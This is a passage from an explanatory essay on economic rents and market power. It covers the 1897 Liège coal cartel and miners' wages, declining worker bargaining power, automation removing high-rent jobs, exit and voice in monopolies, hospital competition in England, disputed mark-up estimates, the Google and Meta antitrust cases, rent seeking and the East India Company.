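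These miners could change employers, and more than half of those in Liège changed workplace between 10 and 24 times during their careers. But the employers coordinated through associations whose members met regularly and discussed wages. About a third of the firms, which produced 80% of the coal, belonged to these associations. Workers could do little to coordinate in response, because Belgian law treated strikes as a crime.

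In July 1897, 27 Liège firms formed a cartel, which sold at least three quarters of the basin's coal. It set a quota for each member and fined them 50 francs for each ton sold above it, when a ton cost about 10 francs. The cartel had no rules about wages, but mines that produce less coal need fewer miners, and if most local mines cut back together, miners have fewer other places to work.

The effect depends on how much of the local workforce each decision-maker employs. In Delabastita and Rubens's model, when firms act separately,

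value an extra worker adds / wage = 1 + s × Ψ

Here s is the firm's share of local mining jobs, and Ψ is the percentage by which wages must rise to attract 1% more miners to the area. Suppose Ψ is 1. If ten equal firms act separately, s is 0.1, the ratio is 1.1 and workers get 91% of what they add. If the ten firms act as one, with the same miners and mines, s is 1, the ratio is 2 and workers get 50%.

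The measured ratio jumped to the level expected under full collusion soon after the cartel began. Delabastita and Rubens estimate that the cartel reduced both wages and employment by 6 to 17% compared with the partial collusion that already existed, and by 10 to 25% compared with no collusion.

These estimates assume that the importance of labour in mining stayed the same over time. If machines had taken over more of the work, the effect of new technology could show up in the estimates as underpayment. Mechanisation probably isn't the main explanation, because Liège's seams were too narrow for most cutting machines, and the timing fits the cartel well.

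The cartel raised its price to that of imported coal but could go no higher without losing customers. So these firms had modest power over their customers but a great deal over their workers. Their case also qualifies the earlier evidence that mobility protects workers, because being able to move to the next pit helps a miner only if that pit is competing for miners.

### Whether workers lost power or firms gained it

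Since the early 1980s, labour's share of American income has fallen and profits have risen. One explanation is that firms gained market power and can charge more. *Declining Worker Power and American Economic Performance* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) argues instead that firms always had rents and that workers lost the ability to claim a share of them.

Their most visible evidence is the decline of unions. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union at the peak in the 1950s, compared with 6% in 2019. Union members' pay advantage also fell, from about 23% in 1982 to 16% in 2019.

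Workers without unions lost ground too. Stansbury and Summers note, for instance, that many security guards used to work directly for large companies that paid fairly well and now work for subcontractors that pay less. In the early 1990s, firms with at least 500 employees paid about 17% more than firms with fewer than 100 for similar workers, but by the late 2010s they paid only about 11% more. This advantage should have grown if large firms had become stronger monopolies and kept sharing the same fraction of their rents.

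Stansbury and Summers estimate workers' rents by adding up the pay advantages of union members, workers at large firms and workers in high-paying industries. They find that these rents fell from 11% of the net value added of non-financial corporations in 1987 to 6% in 2016, a drop large enough to account for the whole decline in labour's share in those firms.

Rising market power can explain the same national totals as falling worker power. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and pays its workers 70, of which 10 is rent. If the workers' rent falls to 5, labour's share drops from 70% to 65%. Labour's share also drops to about 65% if workers still receive 70 but the firm raises its prices until its value added is about 108. In one standard model, a rise in the average price mark-up from 7% to 15% fits the data, and Stansbury and Summers showed that a fall in worker power with no change in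 mark-ups fits equally well.

Other facts help separate the two explanations. Stronger monopolies should restrict output and raise prices, which would tend to increase unemployment and inflation, yet both fell. Across 53 industries, the loss of workers' rents explained changes in labour's share and in profits much better than the concentration of sales in a few firms did. But concentration is a poor measure of market power, since a market with three firms may be fiercely competitive.

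Another objection is that technology and foreign competition weakened workers, so their loss of power was only a symptom. Stansbury and Summers accept that both contributed, but reply that union membership fell by similar proportions in American industries with and without foreign competition, and that it changed very differently across countries exposed to similar technology. They also concede that better monitoring of employees may have let managers push pay down towards each worker's outside option.

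Pressure from owners also seems to have played a part. Research cited by Stansbury and Summers found that companies bought by private equity firms had paid about 2.5% more than similar companies before the buyout, and that their workers' average earnings fell by 1.7% afterward. This is roughly the reverse of the small pay rises that followed the takeover laws.

British evidence suggests that both explanations may be partly right. In *The decline in rent sharing*, Bell, Bukowski and Machin (2024) studied 300 of the largest listed British companies over 35 years, using jumps in share prices after patenting to measure new rents. Wages responded significantly less to these rents after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s. *The end of rent sharing in the UK* (2026), a blog post about the study, estimates pass-through into wages before 1999 at about 25% for value added and 7% for profits. Afterwards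 the figures were under 10% and 1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bell and colleagues reported that firms with more market power used to share more of their profits with workers than other firms did, and that they cut this sharing the most after 2000. The link between market power and profit sharing therefore weakened as workers lost bargaining power, which suggests that security from rivals does not make firms generous by itself.

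### Why well-paid jobs attract machines

Automation can take rents away from workers even if no manager intends to weaken the workers' position. Suppose two workers could each earn $20 an hour elsewhere. One is paid $20 and the other $27, perhaps because of a union contract. A machine could do either job for $24 an hour. The firm replaces only the second worker, because only that worker costs more than the machine.

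Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that using machines to replace workers whose wages include rents can make the whole economy poorer. If a machine costing $24 an hour replaces a worker paid $27, who then takes a $20 job, the firm saves $3 an hour but the worker loses $7. Society loses $4 an hour because the $27 wage overstated what the worker's labour was worth elsewhere.

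A machine replaces the worker only if the wage doesn't fall far enough to save the job. In the earlier bargaining example, the threat of a machine reduced the worker's pay, and the firm never had to buy one. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that union contracts, licensing rules or the need to motivate staff keep the higher wage fairly rigid. The worker loses the rent whether the wage falls or a machine takes the job.

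One study tested whether automation removes jobs that pay rents, using data from 1980 to 2016 on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. Average pay in a group that lost an extra 10% of its tasks to automation fell by about 20% relative to other groups. Everyone in a group should lose about equally if automation only reduced demand for the group's labour, but the better-paid members should lose more if it also removed the jobs that paid rents.

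Acemoglu and Restrepo found that for each extra 10% of tasks automated, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. Losses were smaller near the very top, possibly because machines couldn't do some of the best jobs. The pattern held after they adjusted for unpleasant working conditions, which can also raise pay.

On average, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. The loss of this extra pay, or rent, accounted for about a fifth of the fall in relative pay. Automation as a whole explained 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups, and lost rents accounted for 10 of those 52 percentage points.

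Automation also raised productivity surprisingly little. Its cost savings should have raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but the removal of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90% of that gain. Acemoglu, quoted by MIT SHASS, calls US productivity statistics "fairly pitiful" given the number of new technologies.

The productivity estimate is less certain than the wage pattern because it depends on the model and on assumed cost savings of 30% per automated task. The study also did not count automated tasks directly, but inferred them from falls in labour's share that could be predicted from robots, software and specialised machinery. It assumed that firms automated only routine work.

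Acemoglu and Restrepo's results are more compatible with Stansbury and Summers's argument than they might seem. Automation is one way workers lose power, and weaker unions may make it easier for a firm to automate.

### What this implies for AI

The American wage data in these studies end in 2019 at the latest, before generative AI came into wide use, and the 2026 debate about AI and pay still relies largely on them. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a left-leaning think tank, says that blaming AI distracts from the real problem, employers' excessive power. In a longer report, the institute argues that technology helped American workers overall and that typical pay would have grown even less since 1979 without it. This is compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation hurt some groups relative to others.

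ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) disagrees with three MIT economists who want policy to steer AI away from replacing workers. Part of this disagreement depends on the machine's cost. If it costs $15 an hour in the example above instead of $24, the firm saves $12, the worker still loses $7, and society gains $5. Very cheap AI could therefore raise output greatly and still remove the worker's rent. A firm without rivals would keep the gain, since nothing would force it to cut its prices.

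The patent study suggests where to look for such an effect at profitable firms. If replacing an experienced employee costs $40,000 and the employee receives 73% of that as extra pay, the extra pay is about $29,000. If an AI system lets a newcomer learn the job in half the time and the replacement cost falls to $20,000, the extra pay would fall to about $15,000, even if the firm automates nothing and its profits rise. Employees whose knowledge the AI can't supply could keep their extra pay or increase it. A study of AI adoption would therefore need to follow new and long-serving staff separately, because average pay could stay the same while one group lost and the other gained.

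## How customers fare when they cannot leave

The rent that owners and workers may fight over usually comes from customers, who pay more or get worse service than they would if they could go elsewhere. English hospitals seem to have become better run once patients could choose between them, though not for every treatment. The evidence on prices is less settled, because an estimate that American mark-ups had tripled depends on which companies are in the data. Court records show that Google found it could charge advertisers more without worrying much about rivals.

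### Why a few lost customers can protect a bad firm

Economists usually assume that customers discipline a firm by leaving it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman added that they can also complain. He called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that a firm can get worse when a few customers leave, because the first to leave are often the ones who would have complained most.

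Suppose a railway has 1,000 regular passengers who each bring in $10 a month more than they cost to carry. Its trains start to run late, and better maintenance would cost $2,000 a month. Most passengers put up with the delays, but fifty write to newspapers, demand refunds and badger their politicians. Each of these fifty costs the railway $50 a month as long as they stay and complain.

1. If there is no other way to travel, all fifty stay. Their complaints cost the railway $2,500 a month, so it is cheaper to pay for the maintenance.
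2. Now suppose a small coach company opens and the fifty switch to it. The railway loses $500 a month in fares, but the complaints stop. Its managers save $1,500 a month by letting the trains run late.
3. If a second railway opens instead and 400 passengers are ready to switch, late trains would cost $4,000 a month. The managers pay for the maintenance again.

Although the coach company competes with the railway, the 950 passengers who stay with the railway get worse service than they did when it had a complete monopoly.

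Hirschman developed the idea of the lazy monopoly after seeing Nigeria's railways perform badly despite competition from lorries. The government covered the railways' losses, so losing freight did them little harm, and the shippers who might have complained had switched to lorries. State schools can become lazy monopolies in the same way if the most demanding parents switch to private schools.

None of this makes monopoly good for customers. The railway repairs its trains in the first case only because complaints cause it trouble, and a firm that didn't have to care about regulators, voters or newspapers could ignore complaints. Firms also tend to take complaints more seriously when they come from customers who might leave.

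*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested part of Hirschman's theory on tweets to major American airlines. People tweeted more when flights ran late, especially in markets where the airline operated a large share of the flights, and airlines were more likely to reply to customers in those markets. A dominant airline expects to earn more from a customer in future, so it has more to lose by ignoring them. *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) found considerable support for Hirschman in complaints about local telephone service, although in its model more competition could either raise or lower the number of complaints. Both studies are about who complains, and neither establishes that service gets worse once the complainers have gone, which is the more surprising part of Hirschman's argument.

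### Hospitals that could compete only on quality

England's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge. In the 2000s it began paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment, so a hospital could attract more patients only by offering better or quicker care. Until 2006, most patients went wherever their local health authority had a contract. From then on, family doctors had to offer them a choice of at least four hospitals. The change greatly affected hospitals with many others nearby but barely affected remote ones, which makes it a natural experiment.

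In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). The hospitals with more rivals did not spend detectably more, either in total or per patient. Gaynor and colleagues estimated the benefit at around $479 million a year, valuing each extra year of life at $100,000.

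To measure how competition affects hospital quality, researchers like to study heart attack patients, who go where the ambulance takes them. This helps because when patients choose their hospital, a good one may attract the sickest people and then look worse than it is. But hospitals don't compete for emergencies, so the method works only if competing for planned operations makes the whole hospital better run.

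In *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, Bloom, Propper and colleagues scored how well English hospitals were managed and tested whether competition improved the scores. Governments avoid closing hospitals where a parliamentary seat is closely fought, so those areas tend to keep more hospitals for reasons unrelated to the hospitals' quality. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of competition. In the first version of the paper, from 2010, one extra rival raised a hospital's management score by a third of a standard deviation and cut the death rate from heart attacks by 10.7%, which would, for example, lower a rate of 7% to about 6.3%.

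Cooper and colleagues also found, in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, that heart attack deaths fell faster after 2006 where hospitals had more competition. Later results were more mixed. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) followed almost 600,000 emergency patients over a longer period in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) studied planned operations, for which hospitals actually compete, in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*. The table gives the estimated effect of the reform at a hospital with an average number of rivals.

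| Patients | Measure | Effect of the choice reform |
|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Deaths within 30 days (average 3.5%) | down 0.62 points |
| Heart attack | Deaths within 30 days | no significant change |
| Stroke | Deaths within 30 days | no significant change |
| Planned hip replacement | Emergency readmissions (5.72% before) | up 0.57 points |
| Planned knee replacement | Emergency readmissions (1.9% before) | up 0.30 points |
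| Planned heart bypass | Readmissions and deaths | no effect |

A likely reason for the worse results in hip and knee replacement is that hospitals lost money on these operations. Suppose the NHS pays £5,000 for an operation that costs the hospital £5,500. The hospital then loses £500 on each extra patient its good reputation attracts. A hospital with many neighbours could attract more of these patients by improving than one with none, so it has more reason to let quality slip. Moscelli and colleagues support this explanation with rough calculations suggesting that hospitals lost more on hips and knees than on bypasses. Waiting times for hip and knee replacements also rose more at hospitals with more rivals, and patients went home sooner.

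In the 1990s, English hospitals competed on price as well as quality, and more competition was associated with more deaths from heart attacks. The health authorities that paid the bills could see prices much more easily than death rates, so hospitals had a reason to cut both prices and standards.

So competition leads hospitals to improve the things that buyers notice and that earn them money. The review *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality* describes the results as mixed, but reports that most well-done studies find better outcomes where hospitals compete. Hospitals without rivals seem more slack than harsh, which is consistent with the evidence from the iron mines. The fall in hip fracture deaths was larger for poorer patients, so in this case choice did not benefit only the confident and well connected.

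### Whether American firms raised their mark-ups

American hospitals can charge private insurers different prices. According to the American Economic Association, a study of millions of insurance transactions found that prices were 15% higher where one hospital had a monopoly than where there were at least four hospitals. The monopoly model also predicts higher prices, but this difference is far smaller than the jump from 20 to 60 in the earlier example.

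For the economy as a whole, the best-known figures come from Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger. In 2020 they estimated that the average American firm's price had gone from 21% above marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in 1980 to 61% above it in 2016. Company accounts don't include marginal cost, so they inferred it with this formula:

price / marginal cost = θ × (sales / cost of goods sold)

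Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm buys 1% more of the inputs it can easily adjust, such as materials. If θ is 0.85, a firm with no market power would spend 85 cents of each dollar of sales on those inputs. If the firm spends only 70 cents, its price must be about 85/70, or 1.21, times its marginal cost. If it spends 53 cents, its price is 1.60 times its marginal cost.

The method therefore treats any unexplained gap between sales and costs as market power. If an accountant moves an expense from "cost of goods sold" to overheads, the firm's mark-up appears to rise. Holding down workers' pay can have the same effect, even if the firm has no power over its customers. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026) explains that faults in the cost data can also distort the estimate of θ, so it's hard to tell in advance whether the estimated mark-up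 will be too high or too low.

A more damaging criticism concerns which firms were in the data. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original article's code had dropped 27% of the available observations, which the article didn't mention. Most of these came from companies that don't report overheads separately, at times including Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS. The calculation doesn't need that item, and the missing companies tended to have lower mark-ups, with the gap widening over time.

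With those companies restored, the average mark-up still reached about the same level in 2016, but almost all of the rise came from finance and insurance. Much of that was an accounting artefact, because the database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually omits its interest payments from costs. This method gave the mortgage company Fannie Mae a mark-up of 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016.

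De Loecker and colleagues replied in 2025 that a few outliers in pharmaceuticals caused the different result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire pharmaceutical industry and got much the same result. They say De Loecker and colleagues had removed only the pharmaceutical observations with low mark-ups. This looks like a strong rebuttal, and the claim of a dramatic rise in mark-ups across the economy is now hard to defend.

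Sales did shift towards firms with high mark-ups, as the 2020 article found, and the highest mark-ups did grow, though by about half as much as it reported. But the average existing firm's mark-up fell. This fits better with customers moving to a few very profitable companies than with weak antitrust enforcement letting firms everywhere raise their prices.

Economists also disagree about whether fewer firms now control each market. ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026) summarises work by Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, who note that studies of narrowly defined markets find lower or falling concentration. For example, if a national chain opens shops in towns that had only one shop, its share of national sales rises while shoppers in each town gain a choice. Opponents reply in The Sling's *A Celebration of Concentration* that prices have risen for everything from groceries to concert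 tickets, and that air passengers typically have two alternatives on a route. The point about air routes is better evidence, because prices can also rise when costs do.

If mark-ups outside finance rose by only about 5 points, monopoly pricing is a less likely cause of the fall in labour's share of income, which strengthens Stansbury and Summers's argument that workers lost the power to claim rents that firms already had. The figure is a poor guide to any particular protected firm. *Rising Market Power* notes that the economy-wide method offers less insight into specific firms, markets and causes than a study of a single industry.

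### What the Google trial revealed

Lawsuits can reveal details that company accounts leave out, because lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general internet search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results. Google handled about 90% of American searches. In 2021, it paid companies such as Apple a total of more than $26 billion to make it the default search engine.

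Google sells text ads by auction, and the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up. Judge Mehta found that Google had adjusted the auctions to raise prices. One method was to count the runner-up's bid as stronger than it was. In a simplified example, if the runner-up's $4 bid counts as $5, the winner pays a dollar more although nobody has changed their bid. Google raised prices without considering what rivals charged, and did so in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the usual ups and downs of an auction.

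Judge Mehta also described a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. He treated this as a sign of monopoly power, much like being able to raise a price without losing customers.

The finding on prices is more damning than the one on quality. Google did raise ad prices, while the quality study shows only that Google knew it could probably get away with worse results. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry. Hicks's quiet life doesn't describe Google very well. Even Vaheesan (2026), who works for an institute that filed briefs against Google, calls it "a relentlessly competitive firm" in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*.

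Records like these are good evidence of what managers knew and intended, which price statistics can't show, but not of how often protected firms behave this way. Governments sue companies they already suspect, and lawyers pick the most striking documents from millions of pages, so firms that behave well are unlikely to appear. The records can also be incomplete. Mehta, for example, criticised Google for failing to keep employees' chat messages.

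### A remedy still in dispute

In September 2025, Judge Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. He let Google keep its Chrome browser, which the government had wanted it to sell, and continue paying for default placement. He reasoned that a ban on payments would hurt the phone makers and browser developers who receive them, and that AI chatbots had begun to give Google serious competition.

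Ending exclusivity may not help a small rival much if payments for default placement continue. Suppose a default position on a phone earns Google $10 per user, because it has so many advertisers, but would earn a new search engine only $4. Google can offer the phone maker $5 and still make a profit, while the newcomer would lose money by matching the offer. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that state governments made a similar argument on appeal, writing that without a ban Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

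Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the verdict but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The earliest hearing date the two sides requested is December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They have also been arguing in the trial court over what the 2025 order requires, and Google objects that the government wants more than the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

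Google also avoided a breakup in a separate case. Another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, had found that it illegally maintained a monopoly in the tools that websites and advertisers use to trade ads, but in an order released in September 2026 she declined to make Google sell them. Vaheesan argues that both judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law. More than two years after the search verdict, Google still has its browser, its ad business and the right to pay for defaults.

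### Meta and the market that opened

In November 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, won the case that the Federal Trade Commission had brought to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The commission had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, not just that it once had one. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube.

Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition because people no longer used the apps that way. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent much of the rest watching videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many of its users turned to Facebook and Instagram, as one would expect if the apps were substitutes.

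The ruling suggests that network effects gave Meta less lasting security than many people had assumed. TikTok got around them by showing people videos from strangers, so new users didn't need to have friends on the app. The ruling doesn't show how Meta treated its users before TikTok arrived, when Meta may well have been a protected firm.

### Whether platforms get worse once users are stuck

The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "enshittification" for his theory of how platforms treat people who can't easily leave. A platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until they depend on it. It then makes the service worse for users in order to attract businesses, for instance by showing more ads. Once the businesses depend on it too, it raises their fees and keeps most of the value for itself. Eventually so little is left for users and businesses that the platform declines.

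Doctorow's account differs from that of the lazy monopoly because the managers he describes work hard to make the service worse. The increases in Google's ad prices fit the stage at which a platform squeezes businesses. But Doctorow relies mainly on the histories of particular companies, and examples of platforms that got worse can't show that most do. A proper test would measure quality over many years on platforms with and without serious rivals, including platforms nobody complains about.

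Defenders of the big platforms answer that search, maps and video are free to users and have improved enormously. Vaheesan acknowledges that Google won its users by being better than AltaVista and Lycos. This is a good reply to the claim that monopoly always ruins a product, but a less convincing defence of prices, because advertisers pay for the free service and may pass some of the cost on to shoppers. A free service can also get worse for its users, for example if they have to wait longer before a video starts.

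Google kept its search results good for users but charged advertisers more, perhaps because users could leave more easily. A user can open another search engine in seconds, while an advertiser who wants to reach people as they search has few other places to go. But the 2020 study suggests that Google could have let its results get significantly worse without losing revenue. If so, fear of losing users can't be the whole reason it kept them good.

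Doctorow suggests another reason. Skilled software engineers were scarce for years, and many cared about the products they had built, so a company that ordered them to make those products worse risked losing them. Doctorow argues that recent mass layoffs weakened this restraint. There is little systematic evidence for this explanation, and managers may simply have been protecting Google's reputation or guarding against a future rival. But if Doctorow is right, protected firms treated customers well partly because employees could refuse to make the products worse.

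## How protected firms deal with regulators and governments

When a firm has no serious rivals and its customers can't easily leave, the law is one of the few restraints it still faces. But a firm with a secure rent can spend some of it on changing the law. In Ohio, the electricity company FirstEnergy spent about $60 million on politics to win a bailout worth $1.3 billion. The East India Company went much further and became a government itself. Both eventually lost to the state, but the East India Company held out far longer. How long a firm can hold out seems to depend on how much the state relies on it for money, information and force.

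### Why a rent is worth defending

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would open the market of the monopolist that earns 1,600 a year, and that competition would wipe out this profit. The bill has an even chance of passing. If the firm can cut that chance to a quarter by spending 200 a year on lobbying, it saves 0.25 × 1,600, or 400 a year on average. Spending the 200 on a better product would be the better choice only if it brought in more than 400 a year. A competitive firm has no rent to protect, though it may still lobby for a tariff or a subsidy.

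Economists call this kind of spending rent seeking. Anne Krueger introduced the term in 1974 for an idea that Gordon Tullock had published in 1967. Tullock compared monopoly to theft. Stolen goods only change hands, but the thief's time and the materials in the victim's locks could have been used to produce something. Lobbying similarly takes up the time of lobbyists and lawyers who could have done other work.

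How much of the rent is wasted depends on how many people fight over it. In a model Tullock published in 1980, each contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends x when its only opponent spends y can expect to gain

1,600 × x / (x + y) − x

If each chooses its best response to the other, each spends 400, and together they spend half the rent. With ten equal contenders, each spends 144, for a total of 1,440. Tullock's fear that rent seeking uses up nearly the whole rent is therefore reasonable when many firms compete on equal terms, but less so when one firm has little opposition.

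Firms spend surprisingly little on politics compared with what they can gain. Reported lobbying of the American federal government costs a few billion dollars a year, and a single law can be worth more than that to an industry. One explanation is that often nobody funds the other side. Bribes and donations aren't pure waste in Tullock's sense, because somebody receives the money. The public may lose more from the bad laws that firms obtain than from the spending itself.

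### How regulation comes to serve the regulated

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes, or legal help in fixing prices. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply.

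Customers are harder to organise because each has little at stake. The nuclear charge in Ohio's bailout law would have cost a household 85 cents a month, or about $10 a year. Hardly anyone would read a long bill to save that much. The company stood to receive over a billion dollars, so it could afford to help draft the legislation.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers used many of them and where railways had less to lose from the competition. Lobbying could explain this pattern, but so could good roads, which can carry heavier lorries, and Stigler's figures could separate the two causes only roughly.

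The theory of regulatory capture does not easily explain deregulation. American trucking firms and their unionised drivers both earned rents from regulation and were well organised, yet Congress opened the industry to competition in 1980. Capture is therefore better understood as a common danger, not an inevitable one.

### Money buys power, and power brings money

Stigler described a trade between an industry and politicians. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) describes how one such trade can lead to another. Market power gives a firm more money to spend on politics and more need to spend it. If the firm wins favourable rules, its profits grow and it can buy more influence. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence.

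Monopolists seek influence over governments partly out of fear. According to the argument described in ProMarket, a democratic government can justify seizing or breaking up a monopoly as a way to correct the market, which gives the monopolist a particular reason to gain influence over the government before it acts.

Zingales also points to the size of modern companies. In 2015, ten of the world's thirty largest companies and governments by revenue were companies, and each took in more than the government of Switzerland, Norway or Russia, according to CFA Institute's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm (Digest Summary)* (2018). Comparing revenue exaggerates corporate power, because a supermarket must pass most of its revenue on to suppliers, while a government can decide how to spend much of its tax income and can also imprison people.

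The circle isn't inevitable. In Zingales's account, its strength depends on six conditions outside the market, including the state of the media, the independence of prosecutors and judges, and the rules on campaign money. AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger, that a government may take control of companies. The same firm can gain power over a government and also come under its control, as happened with the East India Company.

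### What employment and lobbying records show

Researchers have tested parts of this argument by tracking which firms gain political connections and what happens to them afterwards. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (*Connecting to Power*, 2023) combined records of Italian firms, workers, patents, local politicians and elections from 1993 to 2014. The records covered every worker, so the researchers could identify firms that employed a local politician.

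Market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to employ politicians, and much less likely to innovate. Firms that employed politicians survived longer and gained more workers and revenue, but their productivity didn't grow faster. In industries where more firms employed politicians, better firms replaced worse ones less often.

Successful firms might attract politicians who want good jobs. To separate this from the effect of political power, Akcigit and colleagues compared firms employing politicians whose party barely won an election with firms employing politicians whose party barely lost. The two groups were probably similar before the vote. Here too, the firms connected to the winning party grew in size but not in productivity.

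The result is good evidence that connections help firms grow for reasons other than good management. It is weaker evidence that connections make leading firms stop innovating, since an old, dominant firm might have run out of ideas anyway. The harm from connections also depends on what the politicians do. In the study's model, they help firms get through bureaucracy, which may benefit a connected firm but leaves a new firm without a politician on its staff to deal with all of it alone.

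American mergers offer a more direct test of whether market power leads to political spending. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) matched mergers to federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They compared the same companies' spending before and after a merger, and separately used differences in how exposed companies were to mergers. Both methods show large, lasting increases in lobbying by the companies and their trade associations after mergers. Some companies also set up their first in-house lobbying team. The evidence that campaign contributions rose is weaker.

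One reason mergers can increase lobbying is that lobbying often benefits a whole industry. Suppose a rule is worth 100 to each of two firms, and getting it would cost 150 in lobbying. Neither firm would pay for it alone, and each would like the other to do so. If they merge, the rule is worth 200 to the new firm, which will spend the 150. In their 2021 draft, Cowgill and colleagues describe lobbying as a shared good that established firms normally buy too little of, until a merger removes the problem.

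Companies don't merge at random, and some may merge because they expect a political fight. They also lobby for approval of the merger itself, but that should raise lobbying only temporarily, so the lasting increase fits the theory better. In VoxEU, the researchers suggest that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account. Regulators now look mainly for harm through prices, output and innovation, so they could approve a merger that leaves prices unchanged but gives the new firm the means to change the rules later.

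### The East India Company

Zingales notes in Chicago Booth's *The Market Power of ‘Superstar’ Companies Is Growing* that large modern corporations lack the power to wage war or detain people. The English East India Company had both powers. A royal charter of 1600 gave it the sole right to English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, and it needed political support to keep that right. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the company had spent more than £80,000 on "special service" in 1693, apparently much of it on bribes. Parliament sent the company's former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London.

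In India the Company at first depended on the permission of local rulers. In 1757 its army, under Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which Clive expected to bring in about £1.65 million a year after expenses. The Company had been shipping silver from Britain to pay for Bengal's cloth, but now it could pay with taxes collected from the people who made it. Its agents also forced weavers into contracts and punished them for selling to anyone else.

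The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. Warren Hastings, who took over as governor in 1772, put the deaths at a third or more of the population, which later writers turned into a figure of 10 million. Some recent historians estimate between one and two million. The Company's net tax receipts from Bengal hardly suffered:

| Year | Net land revenue (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| 1768 | 15.3 |
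| 1769 | 13.1 |
| 1770 | 14.0 |
| 1771 | 15.7 |

Tax receipts in 1771 were higher than before the famine, although far fewer people were left to pay. Hastings reported that collectors had kept receipts up by force. One method was a surcharge that made survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

The Company didn't cause the drought, and earlier rulers had also taxed Bengal heavily. Adam Smith nevertheless thought the Company's employees had made matters worse by restricting the rice trade. Even a selfish firm should have wanted its taxpayers alive, so the profit motive alone doesn't explain its conduct very well. Smith thought the people in charge acted this way because they did not expect to stay. A Company official hoped to make a fortune through private trade and take it home within a few years, while the shareholders in London wanted immediate dividends.

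The East India Company had already spent much of the gain it expected. It had raised its dividend to 12.5% and promised to pay the British government £400,000 a year from 1767. But its wars cost more than it had planned, and unsold tea filled its warehouses. A banking crisis in June 1772 then cut off its credit, and it had to ask the government for help.

In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta, and gave ministers the right to see the Company's letters about its revenue and political affairs. Parliament also limited dividends until the Company repaid the loan. A separate act helped the Company sell its surplus tea in America, where protesters threw some of it into Boston harbour.

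The East India Company had many friends in Parliament, including shareholders and men who had returned rich from India. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand control of it to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Company campaigned hard against it, and King George III let it be known that he would treat any lord who supported it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the government. William Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 created a government board with power over the Company's political decisions but left the directors their valuable right to hand out jobs.

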